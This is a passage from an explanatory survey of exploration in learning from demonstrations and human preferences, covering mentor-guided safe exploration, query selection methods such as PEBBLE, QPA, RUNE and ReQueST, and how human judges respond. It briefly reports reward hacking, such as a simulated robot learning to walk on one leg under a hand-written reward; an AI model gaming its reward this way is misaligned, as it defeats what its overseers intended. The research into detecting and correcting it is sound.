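Suppose someone warns the kitchen robot from the earlier example to keep its gripper away from the hot stove. If its average error on its cooking goals is 0.30 both before and after the lesson, its progress is zero. If it heeds the warning and reaches around the stove, the error may rise to 0.35, making progress negative. The interest of listening to this teacher then falls below that of every other strategy, so the robot listens only when it picks a strategy at random, which it does in 5% of episodes. With seven strategies, this teacher gets about 0.7% of episodes. Lowering the teacher's cost doesn't help, because zero progress divided by any cost is still zero.

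The algorithm's resistance to bad teachers makes this worse. It drops a teacher whose demonstrations bring no improvement, so it would treat someone who only gives warnings like someone who repeats the same useless demonstration. Another problem is that a learner asks for help less as its skills grow, although a more skilled robot can usually do more damage.

A designer could count damage as part of the error. A lesson about the stove would then register as progress, but only if the robot had already been burning itself. Because progress is measured as a drop in error, a warning that prevented the first burn would not count.

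No experiment seems to have tested this risk directly. In the ball experiment, all three teachers show how to achieve a result, and no throw breaks a rule. The partner in *Help Me Explore* only proposes goals. People could criticise what Leonardo did, but nothing on the toy box was off limits. A direct test would need a teacher whose lessons prevent harm without improving any skill, and would record how often the learner still consulted that teacher.

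### Letting a mentor do the exploring

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that a very thorough explorer will eventually be either destroyed or incapacitated. Their result covers *asymptotically optimal* agents, which come to do as well as possible from wherever they find themselves, in any environment that a computer program could describe. They assume that the real environment doesn't offer close to the maximum reward for ever. Under that assumption, every event either happens to the agent at some point or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent never again gets a recognisable chance to bring it about. If the agent's own destruction becomes inaccessible, they call the agent incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of its ability before it could no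 longer destroy itself.

The proof relies on imaginary worlds. Take any course of action, such as pressing an unmarked button. There is a possible world that looks just like the real one until the agent has pressed the button ten times, and then pays the maximum reward for ever. An agent that gave up after nine presses would fail in that world, so it wouldn't be optimal in every environment. The same argument works for any number of presses, so the agent has to keep trying everything, without end. If each attempt has at least a probability ε of destroying it, its chance of surviving N attempts is at most

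(1 − ε)ᴺ

With ε at one in a thousand, that is 37% after 1,000 attempts and about 0.005% after 10,000.

Two of the three agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss explore for information gain. They explore less often as they learn but never stop, so a fading drive offers no protection here.

An agent without this guarantee can stop exploring. In one of their examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5. A second action gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never gives a reward. At the start, trying the second action once raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.59. After a failed attempt at step 100, the expected value of another attempt is below 0.46, so an agent that only maximises expected reward stops trying.

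Cohen and colleagues propose an agent, Mentee, that hands exploration to a mentor. It estimates how much it would learn, about both the world and the mentor's behaviour, from letting the mentor act for the next *m* steps. The probability of deferring is a weighted average, over different values of *m*, of

min(1, η × expected information gain / m)

where η is a constant and single steps get half the weight. With η = 0.1, an expected gain of two bits from one step contributes 0.2 to the average before weighting. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the action with the highest expected reward given its current beliefs.

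Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably falls to zero, and Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor. This is because Mentee starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't keep expecting to learn a lot forever. The proof also assumes that Mentee gives some probability from the start to the mentor's true way of behaving and to the true environment, and that it cares little about the very distant future. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert, but people have to trust it not to cause whatever disaster they are worried about, because the proof can't show that it won't.

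In a test on a 10 × 10 grid, some squares gave rewards and others were traps that gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps.

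Cohen and colleagues stress that this makes the exploration safe but not the agent as a whole, which could still destroy itself while pursuing reward. One reason is that Mentee keeps its beliefs about the mentor separate from its beliefs about the world, so watching the mentor avoid a square teaches it about the mentor's habits but not that the square is dangerous. In the grid, Mentee initially gave every square a one-in-four chance of being a trap, which was probably enough to keep it off unfamiliar squares. With more optimistic beliefs, it might have walked into the traps the mentor was avoiding.

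Kosoy designed an agent with a stricter rule. The agent takes an action in a state only if the mentor has already taken that action there. It therefore respects every limit the mentor keeps to, whether or not doing so speeds up learning. The rule requires a world with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe. Like the bonus that Hussenot and colleagues learned from demonstrations, the rule doesn't distinguish the mentor's limits from the mentor's habits.

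## How exploration selects the behaviour people are asked to judge

A demonstrator or mentor decides what to show the learner. In preference learning, people compare clips of the learner's own behaviour, so they can judge only things it has already done.

The program saves all of the learner's behaviour in a *replay buffer* and picks pairs of short clips from it for people to compare. The reward model trains on their answers, the policy trains on the reward model's scores, and the policy's new behaviour enters the buffer.

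People see only a small part of the buffer. If a robot arm practises for a million steps and people compare 250 pairs of 50-step clips, they see at most 25,000 steps, or 2.5% of its behaviour. A query rule selects the clips, but only from what the learner has already done, so people's judgements also depend on how the learner explores.

### Exploring before the first question

An untrained learner acts at random, so it reaches few states and does nothing coherent. This makes clips of its behaviour hard to judge. Someone teaching a four-legged robot to walk might have to choose between two clips of it twitching on the floor. *PEBBLE* (2021) describes a method that lets the learner explore before anyone compares clips.

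In PEBBLE, the learner's only reward for the first 10,000 steps is a state-entropy bonus, computed from nearest-neighbour distances. PEBBLE then switches this bonus off, and people begin comparing clips of the learner's behaviour. Because the bonus is never added to the learned reward, it doesn't change which policy is best for a given reward model. It can still affect the result through the clips people see, the experience in the replay buffer and the policy the learner starts from.

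PEBBLE trains the policy with *soft actor-critic*, an algorithm that can learn from old experience and adds a small bonus for policy entropy. Whenever the reward model changes, PEBBLE recalculates the rewards for all the stored experience.

The main tests used a scripted teacher, a program that picks whichever clip has the higher true reward. On three simulated walking and running robots, the learner received 400, 700 or 1,400 comparisons. With 1,400, it did as well as a learner trained directly on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues' method, rebuilt with PPO and given at least as many comparisons, did not match PPO trained on the true reward. Robot-arm tasks needed more comparisons, from 2,500 to 50,000.

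On the four-legged robot, pre-training made learning faster and raised the final score. It also helped the PPO version on two of the three robots. The researchers credit the variety of behaviour shown to the teacher. But the teacher was a script whose answers are equally reliable for every pair, so these results can't show that pre-training makes clips easier to judge. Part of the gain may come from a better starting policy.

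The only human teachers were the researchers, who taught some of the learners themselves. With at most an hour of their time, they taught a simulated hopper to do a backflip using 50 comparisons of one-second clips, and the four-legged robot to wave a front leg using 200. They also corrected a case of reward hacking, in which a two-legged robot trained on the hand-written reward had learned to walk on one leg. They used 200 comparisons to teach it to use both. These experiments did not compare learners with and without pre-training.

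### Clips of behaviour the learner has abandoned

Once the buffer holds a wide range of behaviour, the query rule matters more. A common rule, used by Christiano and colleagues, picks the clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that clips chosen this way often show behaviour the current policy no longer produces. People's answers about these clips may make the reward model more accurate overall but do little to help the learner improve its current behaviour.

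Hu and colleagues first showed this with a learner that had to cross a flat area to a goal, using only eight comparisons. Random selection and the disagreement rule both tended to pick clips from places the current policy did not visit. The learner improved faster when the teacher compared recent clips. On three simulated walking and running tasks, they then calculated that the current policy was unlikely to produce the behaviour in the clips PEBBLE chose.

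The *query-policy alignment* (QPA) method picks clips at random from the learner's most recent attempts, usually the last 10, whereas PEBBLE used the last 100. It also draws half of the policy's training experience from those attempts and cuts each judged pair into 20 shorter pairs for training the reward model.

A simple bound explains why accuracy near the current policy matters. Suppose the reward model is wrong by ε per step, on average, in the situations the policy visits, and the learner's value estimates add a further error of α. The total error in the estimated value of the policy is then at most

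ε / (1 − γ) + α

because the errors at successive steps add up as ε + γε + γ²ε + …. With γ = 0.99, an average error of 0.01 per step can grow to 1. Errors in situations the policy never visits don't enter the formula. But the bound covers only the value of the current policy. It gives no assurance that the reward model would recognise a better policy elsewhere.

The table gives average final scores over five runs with a scripted teacher. The last row shows success rates.

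| Task | Comparisons | True reward | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 100 | 949 | 389 | 803 |
| Cheetah-like robot, running | 100 | 812 | 521 | 653 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 925 | 491 | 670 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 503 | 385 | 467 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 100% | 80% | 84% |

QPA did better throughout, although the runs varied widely. On the four-legged robot, for example, both methods had standard deviations of about 300. These scores reflect all three of QPA's changes, but PEBBLE also improved in three tasks when choosing recent clips was the only change.

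Hu and colleagues next mixed in older clips by drawing 20% or 50% of the comparisons from the whole replay buffer, and performance fell. They describe this as too much exploration in the queries. Exploration here means asking about older experience, which doesn't lead the learner to try anything new. Performance also fell when they made the learner itself explore less by removing the policy-entropy bonus from soft actor-critic. Their results therefore favour having the learner explore while the teacher judges its recent behaviour.

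It is unclear how much a better query rule can help. PEBBLE's uncertainty-based rules beat random selection on the four-legged robot but not on the two easier ones. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from teachers who want different things, improved only modestly when it chose the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times larger than needed, and the amount of behaviour in each clip mattered more.

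### A behaviour nobody has judged

Suppose a robot has to carry a cup of water across a room. It can creep at 0.5 metres per second, walk at 1 or roll on wheels at 1.5. So far it has only crept and walked, and people who compare clips of the two prefer walking 73% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, walking's reward is 1 higher than creeping's, so the reward model can score creeping at 0 and walking at 1.

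No one has compared a clip of rolling with another clip. A model that has learned that reward rises in proportion to speed scores rolling at 2, while one in which the benefit levels off above walking speed might score it at 1. Both models fit the recorded answers equally well, so rolling's score depends on how the model extrapolates.

Now suppose that rolling spills the water and people would prefer walking 95% of the time. Rolling's true value is then 1 − ln(0.95/0.05), or about −1.9, but the straight-line model gives it 2. The policy trains on the model and starts to roll. Clips of rolling then enter the buffer, people reject them, and the model's score for rolling falls. An overestimate like this tends to get corrected if people are still answering questions, but if the comparisons have already ended, the robot keeps spilling the water.

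The opposite mistake, scoring a behaviour too low, lasts longer. Suppose people prefer creeping to walking 73% of the time because walking shakes the cup. The straight-line model then scores walking at −1 and rolling at −2. If rolling is smooth and people would prefer it to creeping 95% of the time, its true value is about 2.9. But the low score steers the policy away from rolling, so people never see a clip of it and the score stays wrong. More comparisons of creeping and walking would only increase the model's confidence in a trend that doesn't hold for rolling.

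An exploration drive can correct the underestimate by making the robot roll at least occasionally. However, wider exploration also means that people will use some comparisons to judge behaviour that is useless for the task. A narrow focus on recent clips avoids this and corrects overestimates quickly, because they show up in the robot's current behaviour, but it can't correct an underestimate of a good behaviour that the robot never tries.

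A narrow focus can also produce too many pairs of the same kind. If a fraction *p* of the available clips show rolling, the chance that a random pair contains one clip with rolling and one without is

2p(1 − p)

If pairs are drawn at random, 9.5% of them compare rolling with walking when rolling makes up 5% of a large buffer, and the share is the same when the robot has switched to rolling and it makes up 95% of the recent clips. A pair of rolling clips can show which way of rolling is better, but not whether rolling is better than walking. Keeping very few recent attempts doesn't always help, and Hu and colleagues suggest a similar reason, which is that the paired clips are more likely to be alike.

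A reward model can also work for the policy that trained alongside it and fail for another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) used learned rewards to train new policies from scratch. Some of these rewards failed, and how badly they failed could depend on which behaviour the training data contained. A new policy may pass through situations that the original learner had skipped or already left behind, where the reward model has to extrapolate. The original learner can therefore score well even if the model hasn't captured what people want.

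### Asking about recent behaviour without losing variety

Later methods are designed to keep the comparisons relevant to the current policy while limiting the errors that a narrow focus causes. *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Heo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces PoLiCER, which chooses clips by how likely the current policy is to produce them. An old clip can still be used if the learner would still behave that way. Heo, Kim and colleagues warn that this rule alone gives guidance that is too local, and that the reward model may overfit to early answers and overestimate rewards. PoLiCER therefore resets the reward model and the value estimates from time to time, using the value estimates to decide when. It outperformed existing methods on walking and robot-arm tasks.

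A reset can remove a bad extrapolation, but it adds no new behaviour to the buffer. In *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) also change how the learner explores. They found that reward models are reliable for behaviour like that in the judged clips but unreliable for unfamiliar behaviour. Mistakes about behaviour close to the current policy do the most harm because they misdirect its next update. Their method sends the learner into rarely sampled situations near its current behaviour, then requests judgements on a mix of familiar and unfamiliar clips. In the cup example, this would help if rolling were a small step from walking, but it would help less if the robot had to learn several new movements first.

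*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) selects clips that should be easy to compare. Its rule takes random pairs from the buffer, keeps the 30% with the most movement and selects those whose two clips differ most in the direction the robot's hand moves. It tends to leave out clips of an arm that barely moves, which an uncertainty-based rule might select.

SENIOR also gives the learner an intrinsic reward based on the ratio

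density of a position in the preference data / density of that position in the learner's experience

The bonus depends on the ratio of a position's density in the preference data to its density in the learner's experience. If these densities are 0.2 and 0.1, the ratio is 2. If further visits raise the density in the learner's experience to 0.4, the ratio falls to 0.5. The bonus therefore steers the learner towards positions that people favour but that it has seldom visited. Ni and colleagues rescale the ratio to between 0 and 1 and give it a weight, β, that starts at 0.1 and shrinks during training. By 200,000 steps, a robot learning to lock a door was concentrating on the area around the lock.

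However, a position far from anything in the preference data gets a ratio near zero, no matter how new it is. This drive therefore makes exploration more relevant to what people have already judged, but does little to uncover good behaviour that nobody has judged.

On six simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher, adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average success rate after a million steps from 53% to 86%. Adding it to MRN, another preference-learning method, raised the rate from 54% to 97%. The best competing method, which used a bonus for uncertainty about the learned reward, reached 70%. Adding either part of SENIOR, the query rule or the bonus, to MRN also improved on MRN alone. The query rule probably helped because clips with more movement were more relevant to the tasks. It can't have helped by making the teacher's job easier, because the scripted teacher had no trouble with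 any pair.

QPA and PEBBLE both had an average success rate of 53% in these tests. For unlocking a door, Hu and colleagues had reported 80% for QPA and 74% for PEBBLE with 2,000 comparisons, while Ni and colleagues found 28% for QPA and 52% for PEBBLE with 1,000. Each figure comes from five runs. The advantage of asking only about recent clips evidently depends on the task and the number of comparisons, or is too small to measure reliably with so few runs.

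*PB²* (Driss, Davey and Akrour, 2025) shows how a learner that asks only about its recent behaviour can get stuck. In one navigation task, four initial comparisons led the reward model to favour the upper left of the map, while the goal was elsewhere. After 20 comparisons, a learner using QPA was still in the wrong area.

Their method trains three policies at once on the same reward model. One simply maximises the learned reward. The others also receive a drive for being distinguishable:

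λ log q(i | s)

Here q is a network's estimate of the probability that policy *i* produced state *s*. If the network can't tell the three policies apart, q is 1/3, and with λ = 0.25 the drive subtracts 0.27 per step. If it identifies the policy with certainty, the drive subtracts nothing. The policies therefore learn to behave differently, and people compare clips from all three. In the navigation task, this variety led to the high-reward area.

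The drive applies only while a policy earns at least 90% of the learned reward that the first policy earns. This keeps the policies to behaviour the reward model scores highly, but limits what they can discover. If the model wrongly scores rolling at −2, a policy that starts to roll falls below the threshold and loses its incentive to be different.

In the navigation task, Driss and colleagues' method scored −211 after four comparisons and QPA scored −406 (higher is better). After ten comparisons, QPA was slightly ahead, at −112 against −127. In a maze, Driss and colleagues' method scored lowest of five methods after eight comparisons but highest after 20. So variety seems to help most when there are few comparisons, though not in every task.

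The benefit also depended on the teacher. On simulated walking robots, the new method and QPA did about equally well with a perfect scripted teacher. Driss and colleagues then had the teacher answer at random whenever two clips' true rewards differed by less than 10% of the larger one, as with clips worth 95 and 100. With this teacher, the new method scored about 750 on the two-legged walking task, while QPA scored 400 and PEBBLE 350.

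### What is known about human judges

Nearly all the performance results for these methods come from simulated teachers. A scripted teacher adds up true rewards, so it doesn't get tired, dislike an odd movement or change its standards. None of the human studies here tested whether clips produced by an exploration drive are harder to judge than other clips, but they give some reasons to expect people to respond differently from a script.

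People make more mistakes when the clips they compare are similar. In *S-EPOA* (2024), people watched pairs of clips and chose the one that better met an instruction, such as to run as fast as possible. The closer the two clips were in true reward, the less often people chose the one with the higher reward. *S-EPOA* warns that rules for finding informative pairs can make this worse. A reward model is most uncertain about a pair when it predicts nearly equal total rewards for the two clips, and people may find such pairs hard to judge too. Exploration could help by making the two clips more different, as Driss and colleagues intended.

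People also judge things that the true reward leaves out. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips of simulated robots. For some pairs, most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower true reward because the higher-scoring one looked clumsy or indirect. A drive for novelty may produce many such movements, and people might reject them even when they score well enough for a scripted teacher to accept them.

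Hu and colleagues found a similar difference when two people gave 100 comparisons for the running task. The robots trained by people ran more naturally than those trained by a scripted teacher, which sometimes learned to roll over. The script ranked a robot that was lying down but still sliding forward above one that was standing still. QPA also learned more from the human comparisons than PEBBLE did. But both judges were among the researchers, and they could skip pairs they found hard without using up the budget, so the result doesn't include the time spent on those pairs.

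The most direct evidence that a learner's behaviour changes people's standards comes from a study in which people scored behaviour rather than comparing examples of it. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each move, people gave a score from −50 (punishment) to 50 (praise). The experimenters fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. It did badly, acceptably or well in its first two attempts, depending on the group, but took the same acceptable but indirect route in the third attempt for every group.

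People who had seen bad behaviour praised the first step of that route as an improvement, giving it an average score of 9.8. People who had seen acceptable or good behaviour criticised the same step, giving it average scores of −18.3 and −10.8 respectively.

A drive could have the same effect by making the learner perform badly while it explores, because people might then praise mediocre actions that they would criticise later. If a reward model trains on equal numbers of scores from the bad and good conditions, its best single estimate for that step is −0.5, which is almost neutral and matches neither group's scores.

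MacGlashan and colleagues suggest treating such scores as judgements of *advantage*, meaning how much better an action is than the learner's usual behaviour in the same situation. An action worth 5 has an advantage of 2 when the usual behaviour is worth 3, and of 4 when exploration has lowered that value to 1. An algorithm designed for this can use the scores to improve the current policy, but it should not store them as permanent measures of the action's value.

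Comparisons should be less sensitive to this effect, because the person sees both clips together and an overall shift in standards affects both. But people might still change which qualities they care about. After watching a robot fall over repeatedly, someone might prefer a steady robot that barely moves to a fast one that stumbles.

Instructions can limit such changes. *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning (2024)* reports a study in which seven people taught one pole-swinging task and 12 taught another. Before starting, they watched examples of success and failure and were told that balancing the pole and then dropping it was better than barely moving it. This probably made their answers more consistent, but it also means part of the ranking came from the researchers.

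## Curiosity about what the teacher wants

A novelty bonus rewards all unfamiliar behaviour alike. If the robot that carries a cup of water has never rolled on its wheels or pointed its camera at the ceiling, trying either one earns the bonus, although only rolling could change how well it does its job. A designer can instead reward the learner for trying behaviour when it is unsure whether the teacher would like it. Many preference learners can already measure this uncertainty, because they train several reward models and use the disagreement among them to choose questions for the teacher. The same disagreement can also guide their actions.

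### A bonus for disagreement about reward

Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, call their version RUNE. At step *t*, the learner receives

total reward = mean of the reward models + β_t × their standard deviation

β_t = β₀ (1 − ρ)ᵗ

Three reward models train on the same answers, but with different random starting weights and with the answers grouped into different batches. Their predictions lie between −1 and 1. The bonus weight starts at β₀ = 0.05 and shrinks at a rate ρ that Liang and colleagues tuned.

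Suppose the models agree about walking with the cup but not about rolling:

| Action | Predictions | Mean | Standard deviation | Total at β = 0.05 | Total at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Rolling | 0.98, 0.49, 0.00 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.510 | 0.498 |

At first the robot prefers to roll, which produces clips of rolling for people to judge. If nobody judges them, its preference switches back to walking once β falls below 0.025. With ρ = 0.0001, β takes about 6,900 steps to fall that far.

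The bonus is small, at most 0.047 per step, because three predictions between −1 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.94. It can decide between actions with similar average predictions, but it can't make the learner try one whose average prediction is much lower. It also doesn't help correct a mistake that all three models share, because their predictions then don't differ.

Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE, the method that lets a learner explore before the first question, and tested it on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The scripted teacher made no mistakes. The table shows some of the final success rates as means and standard deviations over five runs.

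| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |
| Sweep Into | 5,000 | 80% ± 8 | 90% ± 14 |
| Drawer Open | 5,000 | 94% ± 8 | 99% ± 2 |
| Door Unlock | 2,500 | 64% ± 45 | 80% ± 40 |
| Window Close | 500 | 86% ± 28 | 99% ± 2 |
| Door Close | 500 | 80% ± 40 | 100% ± 0 |

Some of these gains may depend on the result of a single run, since four perfect runs and one complete failure would give 80% ± 40. The consistency of the gains is better evidence, because RUNE raised the average in 10 of the 12 combinations of task and budget and left it at 100% in the other 2.

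They also gave PEBBLE three bonuses for novelty in the world: state entropy, disagreement about the next state and prediction error. All three made it learn faster, and RUNE made it learn faster still on every task. The comparison uses learning curves, again over five runs, so it is better evidence of speed than of final success.

RUNE sets its bonus weight by elapsed training time, whether or not anyone is still answering questions. If the comparisons run out early, the reward models stop changing, and the learner keeps earning a bonus for behaviour that nobody will judge.

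### Planning with three kinds of uncertainty

Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *UBP2*, tie the drive to the feedback budget instead. Their learner trains ensembles that predict the reward, the next state and the long-run value. Before each action, it simulates many possible sequences of H actions and gives each one the score

Σ γᵗ (reward + λ_r × reward uncertainty + λ_d × world uncertainty) + γᴴ (value + λ_q × value uncertainty)

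The sum runs over the H simulated steps, and the last term stands for everything after them. The learner takes the first action of the best sequence and then plans again. The three weights λ adjust automatically. A separate rule picks clips for the teacher that combine high predicted reward with high uncertainty about it. When the feedback budget runs out, the planner switches off and a policy that has been training alongside it takes over. This policy has a bonus for keeping its actions varied but none for uncertainty.

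Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks with a simulated teacher, using 5 to 15 runs per task. They averaged success over a million training steps, so the scores reflect both how early and how well each method learned. UBP2 scored 76.1%, RUNE 60.8% and MRN, a preference learner without such a bonus, 61.6%. UBP2's advantage varied by task. It scored 77.7% on Drawer Open (standard error 4.9) against RUNE's 35.9% (12.8), but RUNE led on Coffee Button, 90.4% to 86.2%.

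They then removed parts of the method, with five runs per task:

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full method | 76.1% |
| No reward uncertainty in planning | 75.5% |
| No value uncertainty in planning | 74.3% |
| No world uncertainty in planning | 69.8% |
| No special rule for choosing clips | 69.3% |
| None of the four | 62.6% |

In UBP2, acting out of curiosity about the reward added only 0.6 points, too little to distinguish from chance with so few runs, while acting out of curiosity about the world added 6.3. However, the rule for choosing clips also uses uncertainty about the reward, and removing that rule lowered performance by 6.8 points. That uncertainty therefore seems to have helped mainly in choosing which clips to ask about. In RUNE, by contrast, the bonus for uncertainty about the reward beat bonuses for novelty in the world. The results may differ because UBP2 plans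 with a world model and depends on its accuracy, while RUNE has no world model.

### Drones and outdated reward models

A reward model can also disagree with the others because it is bad. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, used five reward models to train simulated drones to fly continuous vertical loops. Before each retraining, their method tests every model on the newest answers and restarts the worst one from random weights. Their bonus is the absolute value of a random number drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same standard deviation as the models' predictions. It averages about 0.8 times that standard deviation, compared with 0.05 times for RUNE, though the reward scales differ.

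| Method | Best average score (three runs) |
|---|---|
| Hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 |
| Ordinary preference learning | 239 ± 158 |
| With a reward model that allows for uncertainty | 281 ± 187 |
| With the bonus as well | 154 ± 174 |
| With the bonus and restarts | 382 ± 81 |

Adding the bonus alone lowered the average, and then adding restarts raised it above every other preference-based version. That fits the idea that bad models had been sending the drone to the wrong places. But no version used restarts without the bonus, so the bonus may not have helped at all, and three runs with such large spreads are weak evidence. On a simulated walking task, the bonus raised the score even without restarts.

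Most of these answers came from a script that applied the hand-written reward. When the person who wrote that reward judged 1,000 pairs, their judgements matched it only 60.7% of the time, excluding ties, so a scripted teacher is a poor guide to how even its own author would answer. Drones trained on the person's answers still flew the loops, both in simulation and in reality.

### Uncertainty that could change the decision

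A learner doesn't need to find out everything its teacher wants. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has four moves to collect food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. The map has a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the apple and the corn. To learn the whole reward, the robot would have to ask about all four foods, but it can find the best route by asking about those two.

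Their method samples several reward functions that fit the answers so far and finds a good policy for each. It then picks the two policies, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in total reward is most uncertain:

G(π₁) − G(π₂) = Σ (visits to *s* under π₁ − visits to *s* under π₂) × r(s)

The sum runs over all states *s*. Anything both policies visit equally often, such as the cherry, cancels out. The learner asks the question that should reveal the most about this difference.

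In one test, a simulated swimming robot used 20 ratings from a simulated expert to learn to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. Over 30 runs, the resulting policy fell 2.4 short of the best achievable reward. The shortfall was 11.8 with random questions and 13.3 with questions chosen for information about the reward as a whole. Broad curiosity about the teacher's wishes was no better than asking at random because it led to questions about parts of the corridor that didn't matter yet.

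The gain was less consistent on eight standard movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons. The method learned faster on average but did worse than asking random questions on a few tasks, and it needed about four times the computing time. Lindner and colleagues also warn that a reward learned this way for one environment may not carry over to another. For example, the robot that never asked about the pear would not know whether to go for it on a map where it was easy to reach.

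Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, likewise found that pure curiosity was not the best way to choose questions. They tested three rules for choosing which option to compare with the current best one: pick another strong option, pick the one with the most uncertain result, or mix the two rules. On a mathematical test problem, an equal mixture needed the fewest questions.

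### Asking before acting

RUNE and UBP2 have to try a behaviour before anyone can judge it, which is a problem if the behaviour is dangerous. ReQueST, from Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, asks about imagined behaviour instead. It first trains a model of how the world works, then uses the model to construct clips of four kinds:

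- clips on which the reward models disagree most
- clips with the highest predicted reward, which expose reward hacking
- clips with the lowest predicted reward, which check what the models consider unsafe
- clips as different as possible from those already judged

The user labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and the agent acts only after this training. The cup robot's overestimate of the reward for rolling would show up in a high-reward clip before the robot spilled any water. A weight λ sets how realistic the clips have to be.

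One test was a flat map with a goal in the lower left and a trap in the upper right. The agent started near the goal in training but near the trap afterwards. Reddy and colleagues designed the map so that real behaviour would rarely reach the trap. Methods that collected feedback only on real behaviour never learned about the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model correctly classified every unsafe position, and its agent never entered one. These experiments used simulated users and three runs. Unrealistic clips were essential on this map, but realistic ones worked best in a car-racing game.

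The world model still needs experience to train on, and collecting it can be unsafe, for example when an agent acts at random. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) later used ReQueST with human feedback in a three-dimensional world and reported about a tenth as much unsafe behaviour as reinforcement learning typically involves. If people can collect the first experience safely, unsafe behaviour could fall close to zero.

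### Questions that people cannot settle

Reddy and colleagues mention a reason for a user to stop: the clips on which the models disagree have become "genuinely ambiguous" to the user as well. A disagreement bonus has no such check. Suppose people split evenly over whether the cup robot should hum while it walks, and several models each learn from a separate sample of *n* answers. Their estimates of how many people like the humming will typically vary by

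√(p(1 − p) / n)

where *p* is the true share. After four answers, that is 25 percentage points for an even split, compared with 11 for a question on which 95% agree. The contested question needs about five times as many answers to bring the models equally close together, so a learner that seeks disagreement about answers will keep returning to it.

With enough answers, every model predicts 50% and the disagreement disappears, just as an ensemble's disagreement about a noisy TV eventually fades. But a few thousand comparisons have to cover everything the robot does, so any one question may get only a handful of answers. The drone method also keeps the disagreement from disappearing, because an extra training term pushes the models' average spread towards 0.05 and restarts add new disagreement. It is less clear how strongly RUNE would react to contested questions, because its bonus measures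 the spread of predicted rewards rather than predicted answers, and its teacher never contradicted itself.

Information gain separates the two sources of uncertainty. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, write the value of a question as

uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty left if the person's reward were known

The first term is the robot's uncertainty and the second is the person's. Suppose two reward functions are equally likely. If both predict an even split, the question yields 1 − 1 = 0 bits. If one predicts a 95% chance of "yes" and the other 5%, it yields 1 − 0.29 = 0.71 bits. An older rule, *volume removal*, doesn't distinguish such cases and gives its highest score to showing the same clip twice. Bıyık and colleagues also subtract a penalty for the person's time, and prove that the robot should stop asking when even the best question scores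 below zero.

Computing information gain requires a probability distribution over reward functions, which is hard to maintain for a large network. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) makes this practical by tracking uncertainty along a small number of directions in the network's weights. UBP2 uses the *Jensen–Rényi divergence*, which, like information gain, separates missing knowledge from randomness. UBP2 applies it only to the reward model, and experiments with the simulated teacher could show little about whether the separation helps.

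These measures work well only if their assumptions about how people answer are accurate. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people are inconsistent when two clips are nearly equal in value. *Residual Reward Models* contrasts this with a teacher who answers wrongly 10% or 15% of the time even on easy questions, which produces answers inconsistent with any reward function. A learner that assumes answers to easy questions are reliable will treat those mistakes as evidence about what the teacher wants.

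Conflict between people is a different problem. If half of them want the cup quickly and half want it carried smoothly, a model that pools their answers predicts an even split and appears to have nothing left to learn, even though each person has a firm preference. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that estimate each person's reliability separately and choose whom to ask as well as what to ask. Estimating reliability helps with careless answers, but two reliable people can still want different things.

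*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains reward models for language models to predict the spread of the reward as well as its mean, using data in which several people judged each comparison. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) lowers the reward where annotators disagree, whereas RUNE raises it where its models disagree. A learner that could separate these two kinds of uncertainty could use both rules, exploring where it lacks human answers and acting cautiously where those answers conflict.

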